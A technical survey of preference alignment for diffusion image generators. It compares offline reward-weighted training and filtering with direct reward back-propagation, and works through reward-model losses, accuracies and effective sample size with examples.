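# Offline Reinforcement Learning and Direct Reward Back-Propagation for Aligning Generative Models with Human Preferences

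## Reward models, generators and the two ways of training

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators turn a written prompt into a picture or a clip. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, they learn to imitate very large collections of captioned images. Users want a narrower range of outputs than imitation produces. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual complaints: the wrong number of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles that most people dislike, and harmful content. A second stage, usually called preference alignment, aims to bring the outputs closer to what users want. Developers collect people's judgements of generated images and fit a second network, called the reward model, to those judgements so that it can score any new image. They then adjust the generator until its images score higher.

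Developers can carry out the last step in two ways. In offline reinforcement learning, they score a fixed set of images and train the generator to favour the good ones. In direct reward back-propagation, they use the fact that the reward model is a differentiable network to work out how each image would have to change to score higher, then pass that information back through the generator to update its weights. Both methods use a generator and a reward model, and their strengths and weaknesses depend a good deal on how those two parts work.

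### How a generator makes an image

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Training a diffusion model means spoiling real images with noise and teaching a network to undo the damage. In the notation of Ding and Jin (2024), in *Generative Diffusion Modeling*, a clean image $x_0$ becomes a noisy one at time $t$ by

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

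where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ runs from 1 to $T$. The network receives $x_t$, the time $t$ and the prompt $c$, and guesses the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, times and draws of noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

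Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Systems such as Stable Diffusion do all this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and decode it into pixels at the end.

To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. At each denoising step the network guesses the noise, and the sampler removes a part of it:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-\kappa_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sigma_t\,\epsilon',\qquad \kappa_t=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

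where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's guess and $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. The term $\sigma_t\,\epsilon'$ adds a little fresh noise. Some samplers use a slightly different formula that leaves it out, and then the starting noise alone fixes the finished image. A complete run from noise to image, a rollout, usually takes dozens to hundreds of these steps.

There is also a shortcut. Solving the first equation for $x_0$, with the network's guess $\hat\epsilon$ in place of the true noise, gives a one-step estimate of the finished image from any point along the way:

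$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-s_t\,\hat\epsilon,\qquad s_t=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}$$

The estimate is rough early in a rollout and close to the final image late in it, because any error in the predicted noise is multiplied by $s_t$. This factor falls from about 10 near the start, at $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, to one third near the end, at $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$.

Flow models replace the noise schedule with a straight line from image to noise, $x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$, and train the network to predict the line's direction, $\epsilon-x_0$, again with a squared error. The sampler then follows the predicted direction backward in steps from noise to image, usually without adding new noise. Ding and Jin use the term "diffusion models" for both kinds. The difference matters mostly for training methods that need random steps to explore.

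A typical text model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token is a discrete choice from a fixed vocabulary, so gradients cannot pass through it as they do through pixel values. However, the probability of a whole answer is easy to compute because it is the product of its token probabilities, while computing the exact probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished image takes a lot of computation.

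### From judgements to a score

The commonest kind of judgement is a comparison: given this prompt, which of these two images is better? The standard way to turn comparisons into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every image has a hidden quality and that the chance of someone preferring one image to another depends only on the gap between the two. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, write the resulting loss for a reward model $r_\phi$ as

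$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(c,x^w)-r_\phi(c,x^l)\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x^w$ is the image that the annotator preferred and $x^l$ the one they rejected.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred image a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability of this choice is $\sigma(1)=0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73=0.31$. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training raises the preferred image's score relative to the rejected one's in both cases, but the gradient with respect to the gap is nearly three times as large when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

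Training still works when annotators disagree. If 65 people in 100 prefer image A to image B, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln(0.65/0.35)\approx 0.62$, and a wider gap raises the loss.

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, however, so adding 5 to the score of every image for one prompt doesn't change it. A 1.2 for a picture of a dog therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a better image than a 0.9 for a picture of a city. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out the mismatch between this training and people's use of these models to score single images. Methods that compare images only within one prompt avoid this problem.

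The alternative is to ask for a plain verdict. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, showed labellers images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and asked whether each matched its prompt, good or bad. The prompts were simple ones about number, colour and background ("two green dogs on the table"), so the answers were fairly clear. They collected verdicts on about 27,000 images. Labellers marked 70% of the images for colour prompts as good, but only 34% of those for counting prompts. With $y=1$ for good and $y=0$ for bad, the loss is the squared error:

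$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\,\big[(y-r_\phi(c,x))^2\big]$$

A score of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the label is good and 0.64 if it is bad. The score that minimizes the expected error is the share of labellers who would say good, so this reward has a fixed meaning that a Bradley-Terry score lacks. However, a yes-or-no label doesn't show which of two acceptable images people prefer, and Lee and colleagues expected rankings to work better for artistic or open-ended prompts.

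### How well a reward model predicts people

In the ImageReward paper, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model of the same name and evaluated their annotators as well as the network. They took prompts written by real users from DiffusionDB, a public collection, with four to nine images for each. Annotators rated every image on its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the set. A ranking of four images yields up to 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields up to 36. After two months, they had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts and 136,892 compared pairs. Xu and colleagues then added a small scoring layer to BLIP, a pretrained network that processes image and text together, and trained it by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. The network overfitted quickly, and they got the best results by freezing 70% of its transformer layers.

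ImageReward chose the same image as the human in 65.14% of 6,399 comparisons, which covered 466 prompts held out of training. Random guessing would get 50%. CLIP, an older network that measures how well an image fits a caption, got 54.82%, and BLIP without the extra training got 57.76%.

With an accuracy of about 65%, the reward model does about as well as one more annotator would. Two annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves 71.2% of the time. The comparison is approximate because Xu and colleagues measured agreement on different images, from 40 other prompts (778 pairs), with a spread of several points. They also drew the test prompts from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than most. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts raised the model's accuracy only from 63.07% to 65.14%.

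A reward model's average score over many images is much more reliable than its individual judgements. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by mean ImageReward score and got exactly the order that human judges gave, while the order by CLIP score matched only loosely. Many of the errors cancel over a thousand images. They need not cancel when a generator trains on the score, because training moves the generator towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including what it rates highly by mistake.

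Two other reward models from 2023 appear in nearly every experiment in this field. HPSv2, from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), is a version of CLIP tuned on 798,090 choices that 57 hired contractors made over 433,760 pairs of images. PickScore, from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), is another version of CLIP, trained on 583,747 examples from a free web app the researchers built, where people typed their own prompts and picked the image they liked better. PickScore matched the users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts. However, those experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had hoped to see. The test also allowed ties, which put random guessing at 56.8%.

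HPSv2's accuracy was 83.3% on its own test set and 65.7% on ImageReward's. Much of the gap is due to the images, since HPSv2's test set mixes nine generators of very different quality, while ImageReward's images all come from Stable Diffusion. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. A reward model's measured accuracy therefore depends on how much the images differ in quality as well as on how good the model is. Preference training tends to involve hard comparisons, because the candidates are often two samples from the same generator for the same prompt.

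### Reward models in use in 2026

The 2023 reward models are still in use. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (November 2026) evaluates with PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. Newer reward models replace CLIP and BLIP with a vision-language model, a large language model that also takes images as input. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses two of these, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward-2.0, alongside PickScore and ImageReward. HPSv3 starts from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and is trained on a million or more human comparisons. Its successor, *HPSv3++* (2026), reports 86.7% accuracy on the HPSv3 benchmark, 9.8 points above HPSv3.

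*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest training set, with about 5 million votes from the Arena website, where users compare the outputs of more than 100 generators. The researchers used these votes to train a Bradley-Terry model on top of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. A second model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows the requested object and whether it includes anything the user didn't want. The generator trains on the combined rewards from both models. On Arena's public leaderboard, their tuned version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the original.

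Tests by Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, help explain why the checklist helps. They had the reward model score the same image with a correct and an incorrect caption, and checked which caption scored higher. Chance is 50% in every column.

| Scorer | Human preferences (ImageReward's test pairs) | Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Count) |
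|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not tuned on preferences | 57.1 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not tuned on preferences | 56.6 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The three reward models from 2023 do no better than chance at judging whether one object is above or beside another. A generator trained against them therefore gets almost no useful signal about where to place objects, whichever training method its developers choose. HPSv3 does far better, but worse than the Qwen model that Su and colleagues name as its starting point, so preference training seems to have weakened some of the network's existing abilities. In the first column, accuracy rises only from 65.1% for ImageReward to 66.8% for HPSv3, which came two years later and was trained on roughly ten times as much data. The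 annotators who labeled that test often disagreed, so there may be little room for further improvement on it.

### The shared objective

With a generator and a reward model in hand, most methods aim at the same target, or at something close to it:

$$\max_\theta\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot|c)}\big[r_\phi(c,x)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big)$$

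The first term is the average reward of the generator's images. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the tuned generator's distribution of images is from that of the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally the pretrained generator. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

The ideal tuned generator multiplies the reference model's probability for each image by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, the two images from earlier that split annotators 65 to 35 have a reward gap of 0.62. If the reference model produces them equally often, the ideal tuned generator produces them in the ratio 65 to 35 at $\beta=1$, which matches the human split, and about 490 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore turns a mild majority preference into a near-certainty, and it would amplify an error of the same size in the reward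 model just as much.

Lee et al. and Xu et al. mix in some of the original pretraining loss instead of using the KL penalty. This also discourages the generator from drifting, but it does not measure the drift.

### Two families, and several ways of naming them

The two families differ in what they take from the reward model.

Offline reinforcement learning needs only scores for images or a ranking between them. The developer has a fixed set of images, each scored or paired with a better or worse one, and adds no new images as the generator changes. The generator then trains on this set by giving good images more weight, leaving out bad ones, or learning from the pairs. Because training uses only the scores or rankings, they can come from a neural network, a person or a counting program, and can be produced once, before training starts. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains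 on pairs of preferred and rejected images, the generator itself takes the place of the reward model. A separate reward model may still have labelled the pairs. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) describes reward models both as live scorers during training and as labellers of offline pairs.

Direct reward back-propagation takes the gradient of the score. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and the gradient gives, for each of them, how much the reward would rise if that number went up a little. The chain rule then turns this into a change in the generator's weights:

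$$\nabla_\theta\, r_\phi(c,x_0)=\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}\, r_\phi(c,x_0)$$

That is much more information from each image than a single score, but the reward has to be differentiable, which rules out a person's verdict or a counting program. $x_0$ also depends on $\theta$ through every denoising step of the rollout, so the first factor is long and takes a lot of computation. ReFL, an early method of this kind, appeared in the same paper as ImageReward. The gradient applies to images from the current generator, so these methods generate new ones throughout training.

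Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of images and their reward scores, while direct reward back-propagation generates new images during training and uses the reward model's gradients. A direct comparison of the two therefore changes both the source of the images and the training signal. Online policy gradients are an intermediate case because they generate new images but use only their scores.

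Papers name and group these methods differently. *FestDPO* (2026) describes DPO as learning from offline pairs while avoiding an online reinforcement-learning loop, and some authors would not call it reinforcement learning. Wu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*, treat all preference alignment as a reinforcement-learning problem. Their survey lists the image version of DPO as an offline method and places three back-propagation methods, ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, under online reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ding and Jin divide the field into "direct reward gradient" and "gradient-free" methods. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses three groups: reward-based fine-tuning (which includes back-propagation), preference optimisation, and online reinforcement learning. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment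 and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, give policy gradients, DPO and differentiable rewards separate headings, and *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) also treats direct gradients as a separate class. A web tutorial, *Preference Alignment of Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models*, lists seven approaches and separates offline reward-weighted regression from DPO.

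Surveys sometimes classify the same method differently, which matters when comparing results. Wu, Si and colleagues classify the reward-weighted method of Lee and colleagues as offline, while Lamba and colleagues discuss it under policy gradients. A finding that "online reinforcement learning works best" would include ReFL under one of these schemes but not under another. Classifying methods by their data and training signal is safer. DPO and reward-weighted regression then both count as offline reinforcement learning when their images stay fixed, and ReFL counts as back-propagation because the reward's gradient reaches the generator.

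## Offline training with a reward model: weighting and filtering fixed samples

The simplest way to use a reward model is to keep the generator's original training procedure and change the data, by giving high-scoring images more weight or removing low-scoring ones.

The advantages of this approach are mostly practical. Training is ordinary supervised learning, so it can reuse the code that built the generator, and no training step has to wait for the generator to produce new samples. The reward model scores the samples beforehand, so it takes up no memory during training. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) trained text and image generators on their own best-scoring outputs and had to load only one model at a time. PPO, the usual online policy-gradient method for text models, needed four: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a critic that predicts future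 reward. With a seven-billion-parameter reward model, PPO ran out of memory on eight 48-gigabyte graphics cards.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) could use the size of the image file after JPEG compression as the reward, because the reward does not have to be differentiable.

People can also inspect a fixed set before training. If the reward model overrates oversaturated skies, for example, the top-scoring images will show it. Dong and colleagues recommend this check as a defence against reward hacking. They also used one model's outputs to train another. GPT-Neo, a text model with 2.7 billion parameters, started at an average reward of −1.23. It reached 0.21 after training on its own selected answers and 0.74 after training on selected answers from the larger LLaMA-7B.

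### From the shared objective to a weighted loss

The weights are not arbitrary. They follow from the KL-regularised objective, by a derivation that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out in its appendix. For a single prompt $c$, and any distribution $p$ over images, the objective is

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r(c,x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)}-\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\right]$$

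Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$p^*(x|c)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}{Z(c)},\qquad Z(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(c,x)/\beta}\big]$$

Taking logarithms and substituting into the first line gives

$$J(p)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is largest at $p=p^*$. This $p^*$ is the ideal tuned generator from the previous section, often called the exponential tilt of the reference model.

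Nobody can sample from $p^*$ directly, because $Z(c)$ is an average over every image the reference model could produce. Samples from the reference model itself are easy to get, though, and weights can make up the difference. Fitting a generator $p_\theta$ to $p^*$ by maximum likelihood means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\big[\log p_\theta(x|c)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(c,x)\log p_\theta(x|c)\big],\qquad w(c,x)=\frac{e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

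This is reward-weighted regression, which Black and colleagues trace to a 2007 paper on robot control by Peters and Schaal. In practice, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the stored images replaces $Z(c)$. If a prompt has four images with scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, they get 8%, 13%, 21% and 58% of the total weight at $\beta=1$.

The weighted likelihood and the original objective $J$ measure distance from $p^*$ in opposite directions. $J$ penalises a generator for producing images that $p^*$ rarely produces, while the weighted likelihood penalises it for missing images that $p^*$ does produce. Matching $p^*$ exactly optimises both, but a generator that can't do this will tend to produce more varied images, and also more bad ones, when trained with the weighted likelihood than with $J$.

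### What the denoising loss costs

Computing $\log p_\theta$ for a diffusion model is expensive, so in practice the denoising loss takes its place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(c,x_0)\sim\mathcal{D},\,t,\,\epsilon}\Big[w(c,x_0)\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the fixed set of stored images. The only change from the pretraining loss is the weight, which multiplies each image's squared error.

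Black and colleagues object that the substitution has no theoretical justification. Because the denoising loss comes from only a bound on the log-likelihood, they conclude that the weighted version optimises the reward only very approximately. They also criticise it for ignoring the denoising steps that led to the finished images.

Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov (2026), in *Fenchel Tilting*, give a reason to worry less about the bound. If the weights equal $p^*/p_{\text{ref}}$, the weighted loss on reference images equals the plain loss on images from $p^*$. Minimising it therefore gives the same network as pretraining on $p^*$, and pretraining uses the same bound with good results. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) derives the method by treating denoising as a sequence of steps. It first derives the best distribution for each step, which requires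 the expected value of a half-finished image, and then rearranges the problem so that the method doesn't have to estimate that value.

These arguments hold for a network that reaches the minimum with unlimited data. A real network has some error, and the denoising loss weights errors at each noise level by a fixed schedule, regardless of how they affect the image's probability. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee a matching rise in the probability of good images. The developer also can't measure the KL penalty directly. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) explain in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that a diffusion model's distribution over finished images is hard to track, and that online methods usually replace the penalty with a sum over denoising steps. A set of stored images doesn't include those steps.

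Storing the whole rollout and reweighting that instead would cause another problem. Bobrin and colleagues point out that this generally changes the distribution of the starting noise. If some starting noises tend to lead to better images, they get more weight in training, but the sampler still draws all starting noises equally often.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) cites reports that methods using the denoising bound train up to about 50 times faster than methods that work through the denoising trajectory, with comparable reward and image quality. Those reports include methods that generate new images during training, so the speedup doesn't come only from using a fixed set of images.

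### Lee and colleagues' experiment

Lee and colleagues collected their good-or-bad labels as the first stage of a complete offline procedure. They combined 25 objects with nine colours, the numbers one to six and eight backgrounds to make 2,774 prompts. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate either 6 or 60 images for each prompt, 27,528 in total. Two labellers marked 46.5% of the images good and 48.5% bad, and skipped the rest.

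The reward model was a small two-layer network on top of CLIP, with an output between 0 and 1. Besides the squared error, it trained on an auxiliary task called prompt classification. For every image with a good label, a program wrote alternative prompts with a different meaning, such as "blue dog" and "green dog" for a picture of a red dog. The reward model then had to pick out the original prompt $c_i$ from the list:

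$$P_\phi(i\,|\,x)=\frac{\exp\big(r_\phi(c_i,x)/T\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(r_\phi(c_j,x)/T\big)}$$

The loss for this task is the negative log of the probability of the right prompt, with $T=2$, and Lee and colleagues added it to the squared error at half weight. A labeller confirms that the dog is red, but only this task shows the network the same picture with a wrong caption. The extra loss made the reward model more accurate on new images, and the model agreed with the labellers about 80% of the time on prompts it had never seen.

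For the generator, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{model}}}\big[r_\phi(c,x)\log p_\theta(x|c)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log p_\theta(x|c)\big]$$

The weight here is the reward, without the exponential. An image that scores 0.8 counts four times as much as one that scores 0.2. With exponential weights at $\beta=0.1$, it would count about 400 times as much. The weights also aren't rescaled within each prompt, so prompts that the generator already handles well have more influence per image. Labellers had approved colour images about twice as often as counting images, so the average colour image gets roughly twice the weight, even though counting was the harder problem.

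$\mathcal{D}_{\text{model}}$ held about 23,000 labelled images and another 16,000 that only the reward model had scored. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$ held 625,000 images from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web. Each of the 10,000 training updates used 256 images from each dataset, so the network saw each generated image about 65 times. That much repetition can cause overfitting, which Lee and colleagues measured by leaving out parts of the data. FID, in the table, measures how closely generated images match real photographs, and lower numbers mean a closer match.

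| Images used in training | FID | Average reward on the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Both, plus pretraining images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled images alone raised the reward but nearly doubled FID. Adding more varied images reversed most of the FID increase without lowering the reward.

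The final test used 120 prompts, half of them about objects that never appeared in the labelled data. Nine raters compared four images from the tuned model with four from the original. On half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine judged the tuned model's images a better match to the prompt. On fidelity, the original won by that margin on 15% of comparisons and the tuned model on 10%. The average votes are less clear, because on prompts about objects from the labelled data, raters preferred the tuned model's fidelity slightly more often in all three categories, with a very wide spread between raters. The FID score is stronger evidence of lost quality, as are the oversaturated colours, duplicated objects and reduced variety that Lee and colleagues saw in some outputs.

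They also tried the reward model without any fine-tuning. They generated 16 images per prompt with the original generator and kept the four with the highest scores. Compared with four random images, the selected images won at least seven votes for alignment in 46% of comparisons, almost as many as with fine-tuning, and with no loss of fidelity. In a direct comparison, the tuned model won more often on alignment (20% to 10%) but lost on fidelity (3% to 20%). A good deal of the benefit therefore came from the reward model's ability to identify better images. Fine-tuning built that benefit into the generator, so users don't have to generate 16 images to get four.

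Lee and colleagues expected online reinforcement learning to do better, because it would draw new samples during training and could use a KL penalty to limit overfitting to the reward. They put it off because it needs a lot of tuning. Black and colleagues later compared the two approaches and found that online policy gradients performed better.

### Filtering, and putting the bad images to use

A cruder option is to give every image a weight of one or zero. Black and colleagues tried keeping an image only if its reward reached a threshold, and this performed about as well as exponential weights on all three of their rewards. They preferred the threshold because it is simple and requires no network computation for discarded images.

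Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score*, built a more careful filter. Their reward model was the predecessor of HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on 20,205 choices that people had made in a public Stable Diffusion chat channel. They applied it to images in DiffusionDB and kept the best image for each prompt only if it stood out from the others. With $n$ images for a prompt, they gave the top image $I^*$ a share

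$$p=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{HPS}(I^*)\big)}{\sum_{I}\exp\big(\mathrm{HPS}(I)\big)}$$

and kept it if $p>2/n$. With four images, $p$ has to exceed 0.5. If three of them score 20 and the fourth scores 21.5, then $p=0.60$ and the fourth image goes into the training set. At 21, $p$ is 0.48 and the prompt contributes nothing. The rule works within a prompt, so scores for different prompts needn't be comparable.

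Wu and colleagues also reversed the signs in the same rule to find images clearly worse than their neighbours, and trained on those too. They kept each bad image's prompt but added "Weird image." to the front, so the generator learned to associate the tag with how such images look.

The tag becomes useful when someone generates a picture. Stable Diffusion normally runs its network twice at each denoising step, once with the user's prompt and once with a blank or "negative" prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two guesses:

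$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{neg}}+s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

Wu and colleagues used "Weird image." as the negative prompt, with $s=7.5$, so each step moved the picture away from what the network had learned to associate with that phrase.

Wu and colleagues trained only a LoRA, using 37,572 good images, 21,108 bad ones and 200,231 real images from LAION-5B. Five people compared the tuned and original models on 100 prompts from real users, and the majority preferred the tuned model on 72. Images with obvious faults such as extra limbs improved most, and pictures that were already good hardly changed. It isn't clear how much of the result is due to the reward labels, since 77% of the training images were real pictures that an aesthetic scorer had picked out. Wu and colleagues also trained a version on the real images alone, and in their examples it didn't fix the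 limbs, but the five raters compared only the full method with the original.

*HIVE* (2023) applies both ideas to a model that edits images from written instructions. One version weights the denoising loss by the reward. The other gives the network the reward as an extra input, so the network learns from images of every quality and a user can request the highest reward.

### Repeated rounds

Dong and colleagues' RAFT filters samples in rounds. In each round, the current generative model produces $K$ outputs for every prompt, the reward model scores them, and the generative model trains on the highest-scoring output for each prompt. The next round starts with the updated model.

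They had two reasons for going back for more samples. One comes from the theory of offline reinforcement learning: to match the best possible generator, a fixed set has to cover everything that generator would produce, and the number of possible outputs is far too large for that. The other is that generating more candidates soon stops paying. If rewards are bounded by $B$, the best of $K$ samples beats the average by at most

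$$\sqrt{\tfrac{B^2}{2}\log K}$$

Going from 8 samples to 32 quadruples the cost of generation and raises this ceiling by only 29%.

In RAFT's main test, a LLaMA-7B chat model started with an average reward of 0.77. With $K=8$ it levelled off at 2.18 after 15 to 18 rounds, and with $K=32$ it reached 2.33 after 10 to 12. The starting model's best-of-8 answers had averaged 2.91, so even after many rounds the model's answers scored lower on average than those it had first learned from. RAFT also improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 256 by 256 pixels, a size at which the model usually produces poor images. The aesthetic score on ten simple prompts rose from 4.63 to 6.14 in under nine minutes on one graphics card.

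Each round of RAFT is offline training, but the whole procedure is not, because the changing model keeps generating new data. Black and colleagues make the same distinction, describing Lee and colleagues' method as one round of reward-weighted regression and many rounds as online reinforcement learning.

Repetition also changes the target. If each round tilts the previous round's model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then after $n$ perfect rounds the result is

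$$p_n(x|c)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{\,n\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

Ten rounds at $\beta=1$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta=0.1$, which turns a 65-to-35 preference between two images into 490 to 1. Over many rounds, even a $\beta$ that looks cautious for a single round moves the model far from the original reference, unless something ties the model to it.

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the possible result policy collapse, in which the generator produces a narrow range of high-scoring outputs, and considers it especially severe when the model keeps training on its own samples. For this reason, one method in the survey penalizes distance from a reference distribution. RAFT's text models didn't collapse over 10 to 18 rounds, and their vocabulary stayed about as varied as before even without a KL penalty.

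### How few images carry the weight

A fixed set avoids that drift, but its size can be misleading. When weights are unequal, a standard formula gives the number of equally weighted images that would be worth as much:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on learning from small and unbalanced datasets, shows that the variance of a weighted loss depends on this effective sample size, not the number of examples. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares the problem to an election in which a few votes count as thousands. For the four images from earlier, with scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, the effective size is 2.5 at $\beta=1$ but only 1.04 at $\beta=0.25$, so the generator is effectively training on one image.

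For a large set whose rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the tilt raises the average reward by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves a fraction $e^{-s^2/\beta^2}$ of the data. A gain of $k$ standard deviations therefore leaves $e^{-k^2}$:

| Gain in average reward (standard deviations) | Share of the data left | Effective size of a set of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 15,600 |
| 1 | 37% | 7,400 |
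| 2 | 1.8% | 370 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2 or 3 |

Weighting can raise the average reward modestly without losing much of the data, but a large increase leaves few effective samples in almost any dataset. Filtering retains somewhat more data for the same gain. Keeping the top 10% of images raises the average by 1.75 standard deviations, while exponential weights effectively leave less than 5% of the data for the same increase. This may partly explain why Black and colleagues saw no advantage in exponential weighting.

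Weighting can't favour images that the fixed set doesn't contain, but a model can generalise from the images it does contain. The method is therefore limited less by missing pictures than by abilities that no image in the set shows. Black and colleagues found that their pretrained model never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", so a fixed set of its attempts would have included no success to favour. They doubted that even their online method would have improved the model on that prompt alone, but the model did improve on it when they trained on many prompts together, because skills carried over from easier ones. Lee and colleagues' model also generalised when trained offline, learning to colour animals that were missing from its training data.

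A developer can raise the limit by adding images from other sources, as Wu and colleagues did with DiffusionDB. The weights then tilt the distribution of that collection and no longer keep the generator close to its pretrained version.

### Weighted training in 2026

*Fenchel Tilting* (Bobrin and colleagues, September 2026) is close to the original offline recipe. The method generates images with the pretrained model, scores them once, computes all the weights, freezes them, and then trains with the weighted denoising loss. It adds a more general way to choose the weights. For example, a developer can aim to improve the worst fifth of outputs instead of the average, or replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance.

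One of their alternatives penalises the squared deviation of the weights from 1. For the average-reward objective, the best weights are then

$$w(c,x)=\max\left(0,\;1+\frac{r(c,x)-\nu}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is a constant that makes the weights average 1. They rise in a straight line with the reward, and images below a cutoff get zero. If $\beta$ equals the average reward for the prompt, this reduces to the reward divided by its average, which is Lee and colleagues' weighting with the rescaling that they left out. The penalty is also a direct charge for lost effective sample size, so these weights give the largest gain in reward for a given $N_{\text{eff}}$. That advantage didn't show up in practice in a test on drug-like molecules, where exponential weights gave a higher average reward (75.3 against 71.4) with the rest of the procedure unchanged.

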